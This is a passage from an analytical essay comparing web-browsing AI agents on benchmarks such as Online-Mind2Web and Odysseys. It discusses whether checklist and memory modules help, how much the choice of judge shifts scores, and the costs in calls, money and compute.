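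DeepShop showed the smallest loss, which is surprising because its shopping tasks combine several constraints and so should depend heavily on memory. The drop was 8.6 points, or 13 of 150 tasks, which is about one and a half standard errors. Product pages and active filters may display enough of the constraints for the agent to recover them.

Training also raised the share of steps in which the agent summarized its earlier attempts from 14.5% to 21.4%. Those steps grew from an average of 332 tokens to 542, while the average episode shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9. The agent seems to have learned to write its own summaries when they were useful, much as ATMem's agent learned when to use its record. The percentages are approximate because they come from a search for phrases such as "I've tried".

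In two published episodes, the trained agent kept track of several constraints. In one, it had to put the top-selling men's Birkenstock clogs in the cart, in brown and in size 10 to 10.5. The other was the search for a black leather sofa. When filters or sorting didn't work, the agent opened products to check them, and it went back to the results if one was unsuitable. Both episodes are successes chosen as illustrations. In a review of 100 failures, 27 came from limits in reasoning or knowledge, including shopping tasks in which the agent met most of the constraints but overlooked one. Another 51 came from blocked or broken pages, which no memory could have fixed.

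*OpenWebRL* also weakens the case that modules compensate for a weak model. It reports 38.7% on Online-Mind2Web for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B before any web training, compared with 25.7% for Avenir-Web with all its modules, running on Qwen-3-VL-8B. The tests used different judges, and *OpenWebRL* used a browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, so the gap doesn't show that the modules hurt performance. But they didn't lift the small model far above what it could do in a simpler system.

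### Scores above 90%

Commercial systems have since scored well above all these results. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 completed 92.8% of Online-Mind2Web using only screenshots, compared with 70.9% for the agent in its Atlas browser. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller reports 97% for Browser Use Cloud, a product of the company he runs. That is the highest score listed by Steel.dev, which tracks results on the benchmark.

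The two scores come from different judges. According to Müller, OpenAI didn't publish its judge or its per-task results. Browser Use built its own judge, an agent that can examine the evidence, because it thought a judge relying on screenshots would mistake data extracted by code for made-up data. Müller says the company aligned this judge with human verdicts but gives no agreement rate.

The choice of judge can change a score by more than 10 points. Steel.dev lists Navigator at 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge. Claude 4.5 scores lower with human judges (55.0%) than with WebJudge (59.3%). Scores also differ between trackers. Müller lists the agent TinyFish at 81%, while Steel.dev lists it at 90%. The four-point gap between the top two systems is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the gap between them and Avenir-Web is too large for the choice of judge alone to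 explain.

Browser Use had the coding agent Claude Code run experiments on its web agent, study the failures and revise the design, in loops of 20 cycles. The biggest improvement came from letting the web agent write Python to read a page's HTML and extract data, instead of only clicking and typing. Müller's account of the gains mentions neither a checklist nor a memory module. Code can also help with constraints, because an agent that loads every listing into a table can sort them by price in one line instead of remembering each one.

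This method could easily produce an agent that suits the benchmark and its judge better than it suits users. Müller says he spent most of his time rejecting changes that helped only with particular tasks. The company also kept some tasks out of the loop for testing, and it saw improvements on older task sets the loop had never used.

An agent that scores 97% on Online-Mind2Web fails only nine of the 300 tasks, and Müller attributes these failures to unavailable or altered sites and ambiguous requests. Even a very good checklist could hardly raise that score, so the benchmark can no longer show whether the strongest agents benefit from one.

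### Longer tasks

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with more room for improvement, made up of 200 tasks on live websites. The researchers built 90 tasks from people's browsing histories and wrote 30 themselves, and GPT-5.4 generated the other 80 from human-written examples. The average request is 272 words long and has about six criteria. One hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, travel between them, places to stay and local food.

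| Model | Criteria met, average (%) | Tasks with every criterion met (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9 | 44.5 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4 | 33.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 31.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 42.6 | 13.5 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.4 | 10.5 | 41.7 |

GPT-5.4 completed only a third of these tasks, compared with 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web. The judge seems reliable enough to trust the size of that drop. On 120 episodes by Opus 4.6, the judge's verdicts on whole tasks matched people's 92.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for Online-Mind2Web's judge. Stronger models have come out since these April 2026 tests, so current scores are probably higher.

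A typical failure involved much more than one forgotten detail. Opus 4.6 met every criterion on 44.5% of tasks and averaged 68.9% of criteria across all tasks, so it must have met about 44% of the criteria on the tasks it failed. The same calculation gives about 33% for GPT-5.4. A criterion in this benchmark often covers a whole piece of work, such as finding three suitable listings, and the agents may have skipped some pieces, stopped early or run into blocked sites.

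A checklist might help an agent that skips whole pieces of work, since each skipped piece would still be listed as pending. Episodes of 80 steps also strain memory far more than the nine-step episodes of the trained *OpenWebRL* agent. But Jang and colleagues compared models, so their results show only that long tasks are difficult, not that a checklist or a memory module would make them easier.

### The cost in calls, money and time

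A separate checklist and summary add model calls. For a ten-step episode, Avenir-Web needs about ten calls to choose actions, up to ten to update the checklist, two for summaries, and two to write the plan and the checklist at the start. That is up to about 24 calls, compared with about ten for an agent that only chooses actions, though the checklist updates go to a small, cheap model. Li and colleagues list delay and extra computation as limitations but don't report figures for either. ATMem avoids extra calls by writing its record in the same response as the action, which adds only text.

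An agent's design can affect cost more than success. On the HAL leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks with one agent for $1,577 and 36.7% with another for $246. The leaderboard's maintainers warn that an error has doubled some of the listed costs, and the figures don't include savings from reusing cached text. Even if the error doubled only the higher cost, that run would still have cost about three times as much as the other for ten more completed tasks.

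For more recent agents, Browser Use estimates that running the 100 tasks in its own benchmark takes about three hours and costs about $100 in model calls. At that rate, a proper test of an agent on 1,250 tasks with a checklist and 1,250 without would cost about $2,500, which is modest by the standards of AI research.

Training takes a lot of computing up front but can reduce the number of tokens each episode uses. *OpenWebRL* used about 300 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips for its main training run, plus about $545 for the judge. After training, its average episode used 7,900 tokens, down from 10,900. ATMem's reinforcement learning took about three days on 128 of Nvidia's H20 chips, or roughly 9,200 chip-hours.

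### Weak models or long tasks

These results may mean that checklists and memory modules make up for weaknesses that better models no longer have. Web-Shepherd's checklist scores helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, while a table of candidates helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet on hard shopping tasks but did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A new model can also improve an agent's score more than any module has. Browser Use reports that its open-source agent scored 63.3% on the company's benchmark with the company's own model and later 80.0% with Claude Fable 5.

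The other reading is that the modules seem unnecessary only because most tests are short. GPT-5.4 can take in a million tokens, but its accuracy drops with long prompts on OpenAI's Graphwalks test, which requires a model to follow links through a graph described in the prompt. It was 93.0% with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and 21.4% with prompts of more than 256,000. Müller says the log of a single web episode can reach millions of tokens. An agent can't keep a log that long in its prompt.

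These readings are compatible if an agent can need memory without needing a separate module for it. *OpenWebRL*'s agent did much worse without its earlier reasoning, but it needed no special component to keep that reasoning. A capable model may likewise write down the date and group size in its reasoning, in which case a separate checklist would repeat what is already in the prompt. This stops working once the system has to shorten the history, because it then cuts the reasoning too. Separate storage should therefore matter most in episodes as long as those in *Odysseys*.

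Running one strong model on *Odysseys* with and without a checklist would test this prediction. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 45%, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a single pair of runs could reliably detect only a large effect. Comparing the share of criteria met on each task would be more sensitive and would also show whether the checklist kept the agent from skipping parts of the request.
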